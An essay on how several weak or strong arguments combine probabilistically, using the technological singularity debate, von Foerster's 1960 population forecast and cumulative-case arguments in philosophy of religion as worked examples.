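# Cumulative case or collection of weak reasons: how to judge the arguments about a technological singularity

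## The singularity thesis and the kitchen-sink objection

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which self-improving machines set off growth so rapid that human history breaks with its past course. The singularity thesis is the claim that self-improving artificial intelligence (AI) will bring this about through sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence that leaves humans far behind. Defenders and critics of the thesis both tend to offer several arguments at once, which raises the question of how strong those arguments are together.

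The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it marks a point at which some quantity becomes infinite or stops making sense. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of how people predict long-term technological change, trace the word's use for technology to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that a colleague published in 1958. The thesis now rests mainly on an argument that the British statistician I. J. Good made a few years later. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". People still use that phrase for the process the thesis relies on, in which each generation of AI designs a better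 one, fast enough for growth to accelerate. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the wider idea in the 1980s and 1990s.

AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, notes that writers have since used "singularity" inconsistently and that researchers on AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend) no longer use it much. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) defines the hypothesis using a scheme from a 2012 volume of essays edited by Amnon Eden and colleagues. On this scheme, a singularity hypothesis names a quantity and claims that it will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

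Thorstad and Good both write about the general intelligence of artificial agents, but other authors have had other quantities in mind. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) lists several, including the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, the growth rate of the economy and the total output of goods and services. Eden also warns that the name "singularity" covers two different scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which human beings do, by merging with their technology. The choice of quantity matters for judging arguments. A chart of falling computing costs, for example, supports a conclusion about machine intelligence only with a further argument linking the two.

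### What accelerating growth means

Only the middle part of the thesis involves mathematics. For example, a quantity that doubles in its first two years could then keep growing in any of three ways.

| Kind of growth | 2 times the start | 4 times | 8 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 years | 6 years | 14 years | 1,998 years |
| Exponential | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | about 20 years |
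| Hyperbolic | 2 years | 3 years | 3.5 years | just under 4 years |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth adds the same *percentage*. Each exponential doubling therefore takes as long as the one before, and ten doublings multiply the quantity by slightly over a thousand. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises as the quantity gets larger. The simplest case follows the equation dI/dt = kI², where I is the quantity, t is time and k is a constant (exponential growth follows dI/dt = kI). Each doubling then takes half as long as the last. If the first takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take four years in total, so the formula gives an infinite value at that point.

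Nothing physical becomes infinite, so the formula stops describing anything at the date when the curve shoots up. An advocate needs to claim only that growth follows such a curve for long enough, but even that implies a great deal of growth in a short time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* contains a worked example with a slightly different curve from the one in the table. As Thorstad reports, intelligence in this example doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

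Exponential growth accelerates in absolute terms, since every year adds more than the year before, but not in relative terms, because the percentage stays the same. Thorstad allows either reading but points out that exponential growth can be far too slow for an explosion. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold rise takes almost 350 years. Most authors who model an intelligence explosion have therefore chosen faster-than-exponential growth.

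Whichever curve they choose, the growth has to last, and a famous forecast shows the risk of assuming it will. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* that fitted a hyperbolic curve to two thousand years of world population estimates. The curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, a date that passed only recently. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke: it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the curve implied that a population doubling about every thirty years in 1960 would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

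The actual world population in the autumn of 2026 was about 8.3 billion, according to DeGeurin (2026) in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*. The mathematician Hart (2026) shows in *News just in* where the curve failed. Population took 121 years to go from one billion to two, then 48 years to go from two to four, which looks hyperbolic. The next doubling, to eight billion in 2022, also took 48 years. Women had five children on average in 1960 and now have 2.2, and von Foerster's equation did not allow for people choosing smaller families.

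The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the 1960 paper's projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, so its curve had fit some thirty years of data that did not exist when the paper was published. Its later failure shows that a curve can fit the record of AI progress and still fail to predict the next thirty years. The case gives no positive reason to expect AI to level off, though. Population growth slowed because parents changed their minds about family size, and machine intelligence has no obvious counterpart to that. To argue that AI progress will continue or that it will slow, one has to know what drives it and what might limit it.

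How long the growth must last depends on the final part of the thesis, the break in history. Thorstad collects some targets that advocates have set. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel set the minimum at a machine with a hundred to a thousand times human general intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers considers a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Such systems might copy human minds into digital form or be able to wipe out humanity. So rapid self-improvement that levelled off a little above human ability would not make the thesis true, though it might well upend the world's economy.

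### An objection that cuts both ways

A kitchen-sink argument offers many loosely connected reasons without showing how they bear on the conclusion together. Critics who use the label suspect that a person with one good reason would have given it and stopped. The more flattering term for a case with many parts is a cumulative case, meaning a set of arguments, none sufficient alone, that together support a conclusion more strongly than any one of them. The two can look alike until the arguments are examined closely.

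Advocates of a singularity are an obvious target for the kitchen-sink objection. In an influential 1993 paper, Vinge relied on three mechanisms, which Fisher and Severini describe as the constant acceleration of technology, an eventual intelligence explosion, and the competitive advantage that would drive people to build superintelligent machines before their rivals. Fisher and Severini also cite a count of at least nine overlapping theories of what the singularity is. A reader who finds several of these in one book may reasonably wonder whether together they make a case for a singularity.

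Eliezer Yudkowsky, himself an advocate, raised a similar objection in a 2007 piece for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity and disliked seeing them "mashed up into Singularity paste". The first holds that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. The second, Vinge's, holds that minds cleverer than ours will make the future stranger than we can foresee. The third is Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky argued that these ideas support each other in their cautious forms but conflict in their bold forms. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099 assumes that the world stays predictable after superhuman AI arrives, which the bold version of Vinge's view denies, and that progress does not jump to a new pace at that moment, which the bold version of Good's view denies.

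The sceptics are just as exposed to the kitchen-sink objection. The computer scientist Walsh, in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gives "half a dozen arguments" against the idea. Thorstad has five, which range from the rising difficulty of finding new ideas to the laws of physics. Fisher and Severini call the sceptics the "more eclectic" of the two camps, a group whose members share little besides their disbelief. Some of this variety is natural, because a thesis with several parts can go wrong in several places, and different critics will notice different ones. But a sceptic who dismisses the other side for piling up reasons needs to explain why the sceptics' own pile is different.

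The kitchen-sink objection can contain three separate complaints, which deserve different answers. One is that the reasons are unrelated to each other. This alone is a poor criticism, because each reason only needs a connection to the conclusion. A bank record and a muddy footprint are unrelated, but a detective can use both as evidence against the same suspect. The complaint has force when the reasons support different conclusions under one name. That is a real risk here, since "singularity" may refer to cheaper computing, cleverer machines or enhanced human beings.

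A different complaint is that every reason on the list is weak. A case built on weak reasons can still be good, depending on how weak they are and how many there are. A long list is not a fault in itself, either. Thorstad, who thinks the advocates' case fails, asks them for "many excellent reasons" to believe in the growth they predict, so in his view the reasons they have given are not good enough.

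The most damaging complaint is that nobody has shown how strongly the reasons support the thesis when taken together. The author supplies a list, and readers must judge its total weight for themselves, usually by its length. This can be a fair criticism even when each item is sound. For example, Yudkowsky's three bold claims each have defenders and evidence, but they cannot all be true, so nobody can add their support together. An author can answer this criticism only by working out the combined support, or at least by showing how to do so.

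### Weak reasons and worthless ones

Adding up reasons requires a measure of how strong each one is, and probability theory supplies one. Suppose you think, before looking at your neighbour's house, that there is a 20 per cent chance she is away on holiday. That is your *prior*, the probability you give to a claim before you count the evidence in question. You can also express it as *odds*, the chance that the claim is true compared with the chance that it is false. Here the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

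Now you see a heap of newspapers on the doorstep. If the neighbour were away, you would expect such a heap 60 per cent of the time; if the neighbour were at home, only 6 per cent. The *likelihood ratio* is the first of these figures divided by the second, which is 10. It measures how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update your view, you multiply:

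new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds rise from 1:4 to 10:4, a probability of about 71 per cent. A ratio below 1 would have lowered the odds.

Next you notice that the bedroom curtains are closed. Perhaps this happens 55 per cent of the time when the neighbour is away and 50 per cent of the time otherwise, a ratio of 1.1. This is a weak argument, which on its own would raise your estimate from 20 per cent to just under 22. Finally you see that the doorbell light is on. It runs off the mains and is always on, so its ratio is exactly 1. This is a worthless argument, which should not change your estimate at all. The difference between weak and worthless arguments matters when there are many of them. Ten arguments with a ratio of 1.1 multiply the odds by about 2.6, provided that none merely repeats another, and raise your estimate from 20 per cent to 39. Any number of worthless arguments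 would leave it at 20 per cent.

Worthless arguments are harder to spot than this suggests, because a fact can fit a claim perfectly and still be no evidence for it. One would expect the doorbell light whether the neighbour was away or at home, but people tend to forget to consider the second possibility. By 1990, von Foerster's curve had thirty years of successful projections behind it. A population heading for infinity would have produced that record, but so would one whose growth was going to fall behind the curve a few years later. As evidence between those two futures, the record therefore had a ratio of 1. An accelerating trend in AI that has held up so far raises the same difficulty, unless something about it would have been less likely if a slowdown were coming.

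The prior matters as much as the ratios. Thorstad calls the growth that the thesis requires "extraordinary", meaning that it has a low prior probability and only strong evidence could make it credible. Thorstad gives no number, but suppose the prior odds were 1 to 99. An advocate would then need evidence with a combined ratio of 99 to bring the odds to even. One very strong argument might be enough, but it would take forty-nine distinct arguments as weak as the closed curtains.

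Two people may agree about the strength of every argument and still disagree about how likely a singularity is, because they started from different odds. If the evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of 20, a person who began at odds of 1 to 99 ends up thinking a singularity about 17 per cent likely, and one who began at 1 to 4 ends up at 83 per cent.

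## How several arguments combine: linked, convergent and alternative

You can multiply likelihood ratios when each reason is a separate piece of evidence for the same claim. Many lists of reasons aren't like this. The items may be steps in one argument, or different ways the predicted event could happen, and both cases need a different calculation. Five reasonable-looking reasons can give a conclusion a probability of 33, 67 or 78 per cent, depending on how they are related.

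Premises are *linked* when they support a conclusion only together, so if one fails, the argument fails. Arguments are *convergent* when each gives some support to the same conclusion without needing the others. Reasons are *alternative* when each describes a way the conclusion could come true, and one that works is enough.

### Linked premises

Suppose a parcel from abroad will reach you by Friday only if it catches its flight, clears customs, gets through the sorting centre and goes onto the right van, and the driver then finds you at home. Each stage has an 80 per cent chance of going well, given that the earlier ones did. The chance that the parcel arrives is

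0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A parcel that has to pass through enough stages will probably be late, even if each stage is likely to run on time. An argument for a singularity has the same structure if it requires machines to overtake human researchers, then design better successors, then do so faster and faster, and then keep going long enough to break with the past.

The words "given that the earlier ones did" matter because a critic who forgets them can make a long argument look much weaker than it is. Say a friend has a 75 per cent chance of catching tonight's plane to Lisbon, the last way of getting there today. The chance that the friend is in Lisbon by midnight is then also about 75 per cent. Multiplying the two figures gives 56 per cent, which is too low, because almost everyone who catches the plane arrives. The second figure should be the chance of arriving *for someone who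 has boarded*, which is close to 100 per cent.

Adding support for only one premise does little to strengthen a linked argument. If you promise to stay at home all Friday, the last stage becomes certain and the parcel's chance rises to 41 per cent, but more evidence about your whereabouts cannot raise it further. Similarly, giving six reasons to expect machines as clever as people does little to support the case for a singularity if there is no reason given to expect that those machines would make rapid progress on their successors.

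Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives the full probability of a conclusion only if the conclusion needs all of them, as the parcel needs all five stages. The conclusions of some linked arguments can be true for another reason even if the argument fails. If such a conclusion had a 10 per cent chance of being true when the argument for it failed, its probability would be 33 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 67 per cent, or about 39 per cent.

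Philosophers have disputed this kind of multiplication. Alvin Plantinga used it against historical arguments for Christianity, under the name "dwindling probabilities", and Thomas Crisp later tried to revive something like it for the resurrection of Jesus. McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, objected that Crisp was judging a concrete argument a priori, without examining the particular evidence for it. The parcel example shows why such evidence could matter. Suppose the courier sends a blurry photograph of a parcel on a doorstep, and such a photograph is twenty times as likely if your parcel has arrived as if it has not. The chance that it has arrived rises from 33 to 91 per cent. The photograph is evidence that all five stages went well, so you would not keep multiplying the old figures after seeing it. For a singularity, the closest equivalent would be signs that the acceleration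 had already begun.

### Alternative routes

Now suppose you apply for five jobs and have a 20 per cent chance of getting each one, whatever the other employers decide. You end up with no offer only if all five turn you down, so the chance of at least one offer is

1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.67

None of the applications is likely to succeed, and yet you will probably get a job. (Five employers who all telephone the same unflattering referee are a different matter.)

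The 67 per cent here and the parcel's 33 per cent add up to 100 because denying a linked claim always produces a claim with alternatives, and vice versa. "You will get no offer" has five linked parts, each 80 per cent probable, while "The parcel will be late" can come true by five alternative routes, each with a 20 per cent chance.

This at least partly answers the charge that the sceptics' collection of reasons is no better than the advocates'. If the singularity thesis depends on several conditions, its critics need to refute only one of them. Five independent objections, each with a 20 per cent chance of being correct and each fatal if correct, would leave the thesis with a 33 per cent chance of being true, even though no single objection is convincing. A list like Walsh's half-dozen arguments could therefore be stronger than any item on it.

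But each objection has to be enough on its own to rule out a singularity. An argument that self-improving AI would progress somewhat more slowly than its advocates expect does not do this. It is evidence against a singularity, and its strength depends on how much slower the progress would be.

Advocates can use alternatives too, but an alternative supports a thesis only if it would make that thesis true. Vinge's 1993 paper listed several ways superhuman intelligence might come about, including more capable computers, large networks that "wake up" and biological improvements to the human brain. Each extra way makes it more probable that *some* superhuman intelligence will appear, but not that self-improving AI will. Improving human brains, for example, would not confirm a thesis about AI.

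### Convergent arguments

Convergent arguments are the kind that the previous section's likelihood ratios describe. A dealer finds an unsigned painting in an attic and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of being by a famous artist, which is odds of 1 to 9. Five findings then come in, about the pigment, the canvas, the frame, the style of the hands and the history of the house. Each is twice as probable if the painting is genuine as if it is not. The five ratios multiply to 32:

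1:9 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32:9, or about 78 per cent

As the five findings are added one by one, the probability rises from 10 per cent to 18, 31, 47, 64 and finally 78. If each finding had a ratio of only 1.1, all five would multiply the odds by 1.6 and raise the probability to just 15 per cent. A single strong finding with a ratio of 20, such as a description of the picture in the artist's own account book, would raise it to 69 per cent. Five fairly good findings therefore outweigh one very good one here, but it would take thirty-two findings with a ratio of 1.1 to do the same.

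All this assumes *conditional independence*: once you know whether the painting is genuine, one finding must tell you nothing about another.

The table compares the structures. For a linked argument, "one fails" means that a premise is false. For alternatives, it means that a route is closed, and for convergent arguments, that a finding is worthless as evidence. The entry for linked arguments applies only when the conclusion needs every premise.

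| The reasons | Five of them | A sixth like them | One of the five fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked premises, 80% each | 33% | 26% | 0% |
| Alternative routes, 20% each | 67% | 74% | 59% |
| Convergent, ratio 2, prior 10% | 78% | 88% | 64% |
| Convergent, ratio 1.1, prior 10% | 15% | 16% | 14% |

Adding a sixth linked premise makes the conclusion less probable, because one more thing has to be true. Adding a sixth reason of any other kind helps, though sometimes only slightly. So you can't judge the strength of a case by counting its reasons.

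Most real arguments mix these structures. A linked premise may have convergent evidence behind it, or a backup route in case it fails. Engineers draw such mixtures as diagrams called fault trees. If one stage of the parcel's journey had a backup that worked half the time, that stage's chance of success would rise from 80 to 90 per cent. The other stages would not change, so the chance for the whole journey would rise only from 33 to 37 per cent.

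### Chains, cables and consilience

In *Some Consequences of Four Incapacities* (1868), Peirce complained that Descartes had replaced the many-sided argument of the Middle Ages with "a single thread of inference". Peirce wanted philosophers to copy the successful sciences and trust the number and variety of their arguments more than the conclusiveness of any one. He thought their reasoning should be like a cable, whose fibres "may be ever so slender, provided they are sufficiently numerous and intimately connected", and not like a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link.

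A chain of uncertain premises is weaker than its weakest link. Each of the five steps in the parcel's journey has an 80 per cent chance of success, but the chance that all five succeed is only 33 per cent.

The cable is a good picture of convergent arguments, except that the fibres must be "intimately connected", which is puzzling because separate pieces of evidence seem better when they are not connected. An example later in Peirce's essay suggests one way to make sense of this requirement. Suppose you have a page written in cipher and no key. One symbol makes up about 11 per cent of the text, another 8.5 per cent, another 8 and another 7.5, which are close to the frequencies of e, t, a and s in English. Any one of those matches could easily be luck. But if the page is fairly long, and after filling in those four letters you can choose values for all the other symbols so that the page makes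 sense, you have very probably found the key.

The guesses in this example are connected because a single key has to work everywhere on the page. A wrong value for one symbol would spoil words throughout the text, including words that depend on your other guesses. So each guess can be tested against the others, rather than just repeating them. Peirce added that the inference is good only if no other solution is known that also makes sense of the page.

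The Cambridge scholar William Whewell had described an especially strong form of convergence some decades earlier. He invented the word "consilience" for it (Forster, 2004, *CONSILIENCE*). A consilience takes place when inferences from two quite different classes of facts "jump together" in the same theory. Whewell's great example was Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers used it to account for the motions of the moon and planets, and it also turned out to explain the slow wobble of the earth's axis, which had seemed unrelated.

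Likelihood ratios show why this is strong evidence. If I build a theory to fit the planets, it will fit them whether or not it is true, so the fit is weak evidence. But Newton's theory was not built to fit the wobble, and a false theory would have had little chance of getting that right as well, so the ratio is high. *Whewell on Inductive Reasoning* quotes Whewell's claim that such success "could not result from anything but the truth of the theory". That was too strong, since Einstein's theory has since replaced Newton's.

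Many people now use "consilience" for any agreement between different lines of evidence, but *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* shows that Whewell meant something considerably different. His stricter sense is more useful for judging singularity arguments. Suppose one forecaster extends a trend in computing costs, another extends a trend in economic growth, and both arrive at the 2040s. Their agreement on the date may be a coincidence. They would have a consilience only if both sets of facts led them to the same account of what drives the acceleration.

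### Ten leaky buckets

Philosophers of religion have debated more fully than anyone else whether several weak arguments can together make a stronger case. Believers have traditionally offered several arguments for God, based for example on the existence of the universe, its order, and experiences of a divine presence. Sceptics have usually rebutted them one at a time. In *God and Philosophy* (1966), the British philosopher Antony Flew argued that combining failed arguments does not rescue them. He wrote that an argument that fails as a proof cannot serve instead as a pointer to the truth or as part of a body of evidence. If one leaky bucket will not hold water, he argued, there is no reason to think that ten will.

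Flew was largely right about deductive proofs, meaning arguments whose conclusions are supposed to follow with certainty. For example, it is invalid to argue that because every event has a cause, some one thing caused every event, just as it is invalid to argue that because everyone has a mother, one woman is the mother of us all. Adding a proof with a different mistake does not repair this one, so ten such arguments, offered as proofs, prove no more than one does.

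Oppy (2006), in *Arguing About Gods*, extends the point to valid proofs. One can always join several valid arguments for God into a single argument whose conclusion follows if any of them is sound. But if each has some other defect, such as a false premise, the joint argument is defective too. If even one has no defect, that argument is enough by itself, and the joint version is worse because it is "longer and more convoluted".

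I think this is correct about the arguments but less helpful to a reader who can't tell which premises are true. That reader is in the same position as the job applicant. If five valid arguments each have an independent 20 per cent chance of having only true premises, the reader should be at least 67 per cent confident in the conclusion.

Flew's complaint fails altogether once we treat the arguments as evidence. In the earlier example of the neighbour, "If she were away, newspapers would pile up; they have piled up; so she is away" is an invalid proof, because she might be in bed with flu. But the newspapers still made the odds that she was away ten times higher. A critic who shows that a proof is invalid has not shown that the evidence is worthless, and may not have reduced its weight at all.

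The philosopher Richard Swinburne had some fun with the buckets themselves. Push ten leaky ones inside each other, so that the holes in each lie against solid parts of the next, and they may hold water perfectly well. (Buckets with all their holes in the same place will go on leaking.)

Before Swinburne, the Oxford philosopher Basil Mitchell defended the use of a "cumulative case" for religion in *The Justification of Religious Belief* (1973). According to Brown's memoir *Basil Mitchell* (2013), Mitchell was less concerned with setting out such a case for God than with showing that it would be a legitimate way to argue. Much of the 1973 book is therefore about how literary critics, historians and scientists settle their disputes.

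One of its examples concerns the poet Andrew Marvell. Critics who think Marvell was hostile to Oliver Cromwell have to read one apparently friendly poem as ironic. Their opponents can take that poem at face value but must admit that he was ironic elsewhere. The poem's value as evidence therefore depends on how one reads the others, and no single item can decide the question.

Mitchell concluded that the more disputed evidence there is, the harder it becomes to reduce an argument to formal steps, and he did not want to use strict probability either. He has a point, since the Marvell critics could not simply assign each poem a likelihood ratio and multiply the ratios. But if nobody can tell how much support a case gives its conclusion, the case is open to the most damaging version of the kitchen-sink objection. Brown, who admires Mitchell, reports a former student's observation that the approach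 can appear to have "alarmingly loose criteria".

Other critics disliked the idea that God's existence is only probable. D. Z. Phillips suggested that believers would have to rewrite Psalm 139 so that, for someone whose bed is in hell, "it is cumulatively likely that thou are there". This objection doesn't apply to forecasts of a singularity, which only need to establish a probability.

### Raising a probability and making a claim probable

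Swinburne, who succeeded Mitchell in the Oxford chair, thought that one could calculate, or at least compare, the weight of a cumulative case. His book *The Existence of God* (1979, revised 2004) relies on probability theory throughout, and Czobel explains that Bayes' theorem (the rule behind the odds calculations above) is central to its reasoning. The book also makes a distinction that clears up many disputes about arguments.

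A *C-inductive* argument is one whose premises raise the probability of its conclusion. A *P-inductive* argument is one whose premises make the conclusion more probable than not. If h is the conclusion, e the evidence and k what we knew already, an argument is

C-inductive if P(h | e and k) > P(h | k)

P-inductive if P(h | e and k) > ½

where P(h | k) means the probability of h given k. Swinburne's examples are homely. If 70 per cent of the people in a district of Derry are Catholic, and Doherty lives there, then Doherty is probably Catholic, which makes the argument P-inductive. If a hundred ravens from different parts of the world are all black, that does not make it very probable that every raven there has ever been is black. It does make it more probable than it was, so the argument is C-inductive.

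An argument is C-inductive if and only if its likelihood ratio is above 1, but whether it is P-inductive depends on the prior as well. A finding with a ratio of 20 raises the probability of a claim from 10 per cent to 69 per cent, so it meets both definitions. If the claim starts at 1 per cent, the same finding raises it only to 17 per cent, which makes the finding C-inductive but not P-inductive. An argument can also be P-inductive without being C-inductive. If a claim starts at 90 per cent and the new evidence has a ratio of one half, the claim is still 82 per cent probable, even though the evidence counts against it.

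People in the singularity debate could avoid confusion by saying whether they mean that a trend gives some support to a singularity or that it shows a singularity is likely. A trend can give some support without showing that a singularity is likely. An advocate who has established only some support should not write as though the trend showed more than that. A critic who has established that the trend doesn't show a singularity is likely has not refuted the claim that it gives some support.

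Swinburne's case shows how C-inductive arguments can add up to a P-inductive one. According to *Science, Confirmation, and the Theistic Hypothesis*, a critic's work published by Internet Infidels, Swinburne examines six arguments for God and one against, without relying on any single one to make God's existence probable. The argument from religious experience comes near the end and, in Brown's words, tips "the balance decisively in favour of 'more probable than not'". The philosopher Richard Gale, another critic, calls this "a surprising ending".

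Some of the ending's drama comes from the order of the chapters. When arguments are independent, their ratios multiply to the same product in any order. In the painting example, the fourth clue took the probability past 50 per cent, but it was no stronger than the first. An argument's ratio measures how much it contributes, regardless of when it is considered.

Oppy accepts that talk of a cumulative case makes more sense for evidence than for proofs, but warns that a case built on evidence carries a heavier burden. Almost any claim has *some* evidence in its favour, so it is not interesting that a claim is probable given a careful selection from what we know. Oppy thinks the only interesting question is how probable the claim is given all the relevant evidence available.

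Peirce's 1868 essay gives an example of how missing facts can mislead us. A man with cholera lies cold and without a perceptible pulse, a doctor bleeds him heavily, and by the next morning he is well enough to be up and about. If we knew nothing else, we might fairly infer that bleeding tends to cure cholera. The inference would lose all its force if we also knew that cholera patients often recover suddenly, and that the same doctor had tried the cure a hundred other times without reporting the results. Extra facts can ruin an argument from evidence even when all its premises are true, whereas a valid deduction from true premises holds whatever else we learn. A cumulative case for a singularity therefore has to include the evidence its opponents know of, because adding up only the reasons in favour does not give its probability.

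### Telling the structures apart

The arithmetic is easy once you know whether the reasons are linked or convergent, but specialists have found that surprisingly hard to establish. The terms come from informal logic, the study of arguments in ordinary language. Freeman (1998), in *Argument Structure and Disciplinary Perspective*, quotes a textbook by Stephen Thomas that defines linked reasons as reasons "each of which needs the others to support the conclusion". Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, illustrates convergent reasons with an argument against capital punishment: it violates human rights codes, nobody can reverse it if the prisoner was innocent, it deters no better than a long prison sentence, and there are other ways to stop a murderer from killing again. A reader could reject any one of these reasons and still be moved by the rest.

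ICAR's *Linked Argumentation* reports that the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton defended the distinction between linked and convergent arguments, arguing that people refute the two structures differently. A critic can defeat a linked argument by showing that one premise is false. Convergent arguments have to be tested one by one, and their author can give up one without losing the case.

Some arguments are hard to classify as linked or convergent. Yu (2025) discusses one example, Freeman's swimmer, in *The Argument Scheme-based Approach to Argument Structure*. A man's swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down, so we infer that he has been swimming. Each fact alone is some evidence, which makes the argument look convergent. But the suit might be wet from the laundry and the hair from a shower. Laundry would not explain the hair, and a shower would not normally explain the suit,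 so the two facts together exclude explanations that each leaves open. This makes the argument look linked. Yu thinks both readings are reasonable.

Several people have proposed tests for whether an argument is linked. Vorobej (1994), in *The TRUE Test of Linkage*, wanted to capture the idea that linked arguments are especially vulnerable to local criticism, so he looked at whether removing premises reduces the argument to a weaker type of support. (TRUE stands for "type reduction upon elimination".) Robert Yanal compared the support that premises give together with the sum of what they give separately. *R. Yanal's "Linked and Convergent Reasons – Again"* recounts that Walton, after a long survey, judged Yanal's test the best available, and that Yanal later conceded that it failed many of the conditions people had expected such a test to meet.

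Percentage points are a bad scale for any test that adds up support. Each of the painting's five clues, taken alone, would raise its probability from 10 per cent to about 18. Five rises of 8 points make about 41 points, which would put the painting at 51 per cent, but the true figure is 78. Someone who added percentage points would conclude from the excess that the clues were linked, although they are fully convergent. The excess disappears if you measure support in doublings of the odds, because each clue contributes exactly one.

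The philosopher G. C. Goddu (2006) argued against distinguishing linked from convergent arguments at all. A year later, Goddu examined Walton's theory and concluded that attempts to complete it would make the distinction either theoretically unsound or unnecessary. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, called the matter "a problem unsolved" and blamed faulty definitions. They disagree with Freeman partly about the order of analysis. Freeman (2024) replies that the analyst should first see how the parts of an argument fit together, and only then consider whether they are acceptable and adequate. Yu and Zenker object that Freeman's own test already involves changes in the argument's strength, which would bring the second step into the first.

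For judging a singularity argument, I side mostly with Goddu. We don't need to settle the right label for the swimmer argument if we can estimate how probable the two facts are together, both for a man who has been swimming and for one who has not. The important thing is how well the conclusion holds up without a given reason. The labels still help us spot large mistakes, such as treating Vinge's three mechanisms (accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion and competition between rivals) as three independent arguments because they look convergent. Competition gives no reason to think that AI *can* improve itself at an increasing rate. It answers the worry that people might choose not to build such machines, so it belongs in a linked argument with the intelligence explosion.

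### Reasons on both sides

These structures include only reasons for the conclusion, but most hard questions also involve reasons against it. In *Challenge and Response* (1971), the philosopher Carl Wellman introduced the term *conductive argument* for reasoning that supports a conclusion about a single case, without making it certain, using only facts about that case. Such an argument can include reasons against its conclusion. For example, a cook might decide to bake muffins because a Sachertorte is difficult to make, even though the guests expect one.

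*Wellman and Govier on Weighing Considerations in Conductive Pro and Contra Arguments* (2010) quotes a warning from Trudy Govier, who developed Wellman's idea, that talk of one side "outweighing" the other is only a metaphor. We have no scale that measures the reasons for and the reasons against so that we can subtract one from the other. Hitchcock (2013) adds that weighing pros and cons is only one way of judging whether the conclusion follows. Jonathan Adler, in an article listed by PhilArchive, has asked whether conductive arguments are possible, at least where opposing considerations are supposed to reduce the support for the conclusion. Possin (2016) thinks decades of debate have made the nature of conductive arguments "progressively less clear".

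Govier's warning seems right for Wellman's own subject, ethics, because it is hard to imagine a unit that could measure a broken promise against a friend's disappointment. Reasons for and against a prediction are easier to weigh, because a reason against it is evidence with a likelihood ratio below 1. If five clues each double the odds that the painting is genuine and three others each halve them, the odds rise fourfold and the probability goes from 10 per cent to 31. A singularity will either happen or not, so evidence about it can in principle be weighed this way, although the people who supply the numbers will often be guessing.

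## Independence, shared assumptions and double counting

The five clues about the attic painting multiplied to a ratio of 32 only because none of them repeated another. A skilled forger would have got the pigment, the canvas and the hands right all at once. If forgery is a serious possibility, those three clues together may be worth little more than one. This is why you can multiply likelihood ratios only when the arguments have conditional independence. In symbols, for a claim H and two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂,

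P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H)

and the same must hold when H is false.

### Counting each argument once

In the earlier example of the neighbour who may be away on holiday, the odds that she was away began at 1 to 4, and the heap of newspapers, with a ratio of 10, raised the probability to 71 per cent. Now you see that her letterbox is overflowing too. If this happens 60 per cent of the time when she is away and 6 per cent when she is at home, it also has a ratio of 10. Multiplying the starting odds by both ratios gives odds of 100 to 4, or a probability of 96 per cent.

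That is too high, because flu could keep her from collecting both the newspapers and the post. Suppose that, when the newspapers have piled up, the post has piled up too 50 per cent of the time if she is at home and 75 per cent of the time if she is away. The post then has a ratio of only 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 1.5, and it raises the probability that she is away from 71 to 79 per cent.

The general rule is that each new argument counts by its ratio *given the arguments you have already counted*:

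new odds = prior odds × ratio of E₁ × ratio of E₂ given E₁ × ratio of E₃ given E₁ and E₂ …

Considering the arguments in a different order changes each one's share of the total, but not the total itself. If you had noticed the post first, it would have had the ratio of 10 and the newspapers the ratio of 1.5. So when two reasons overlap, it makes no sense to ask which one really provides the support.

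Suppose a man across the road tells you about the heap of newspapers. You have already seen it, and he would have mentioned it wherever your neighbour was, so his remark has a ratio of 1. Treating it as further evidence would be *double counting*, which means giving separate weight to two reasons that rest on the same fact or assumption. A restatement is easy to spot when it repeats the same words, but much harder when another author presents the same point in a chart.

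Dependence can also make two arguments stronger together than they would be if they were independent. An example is the man with a wet swimming suit and wet hair, whose case informal logicians found so hard to classify. Suppose that both facts are certain if he has been swimming. If he has not, his suit is wet from the laundry 10 per cent of the time and his hair is wet from a shower 10 per cent of the time, but both are wet in only one case in 500. Each fact alone has a likelihood ratio of 10. Once you know about the suit, the hair has a ratio of 50, so together they have a ratio of 500, compared with 100 if they were independent.

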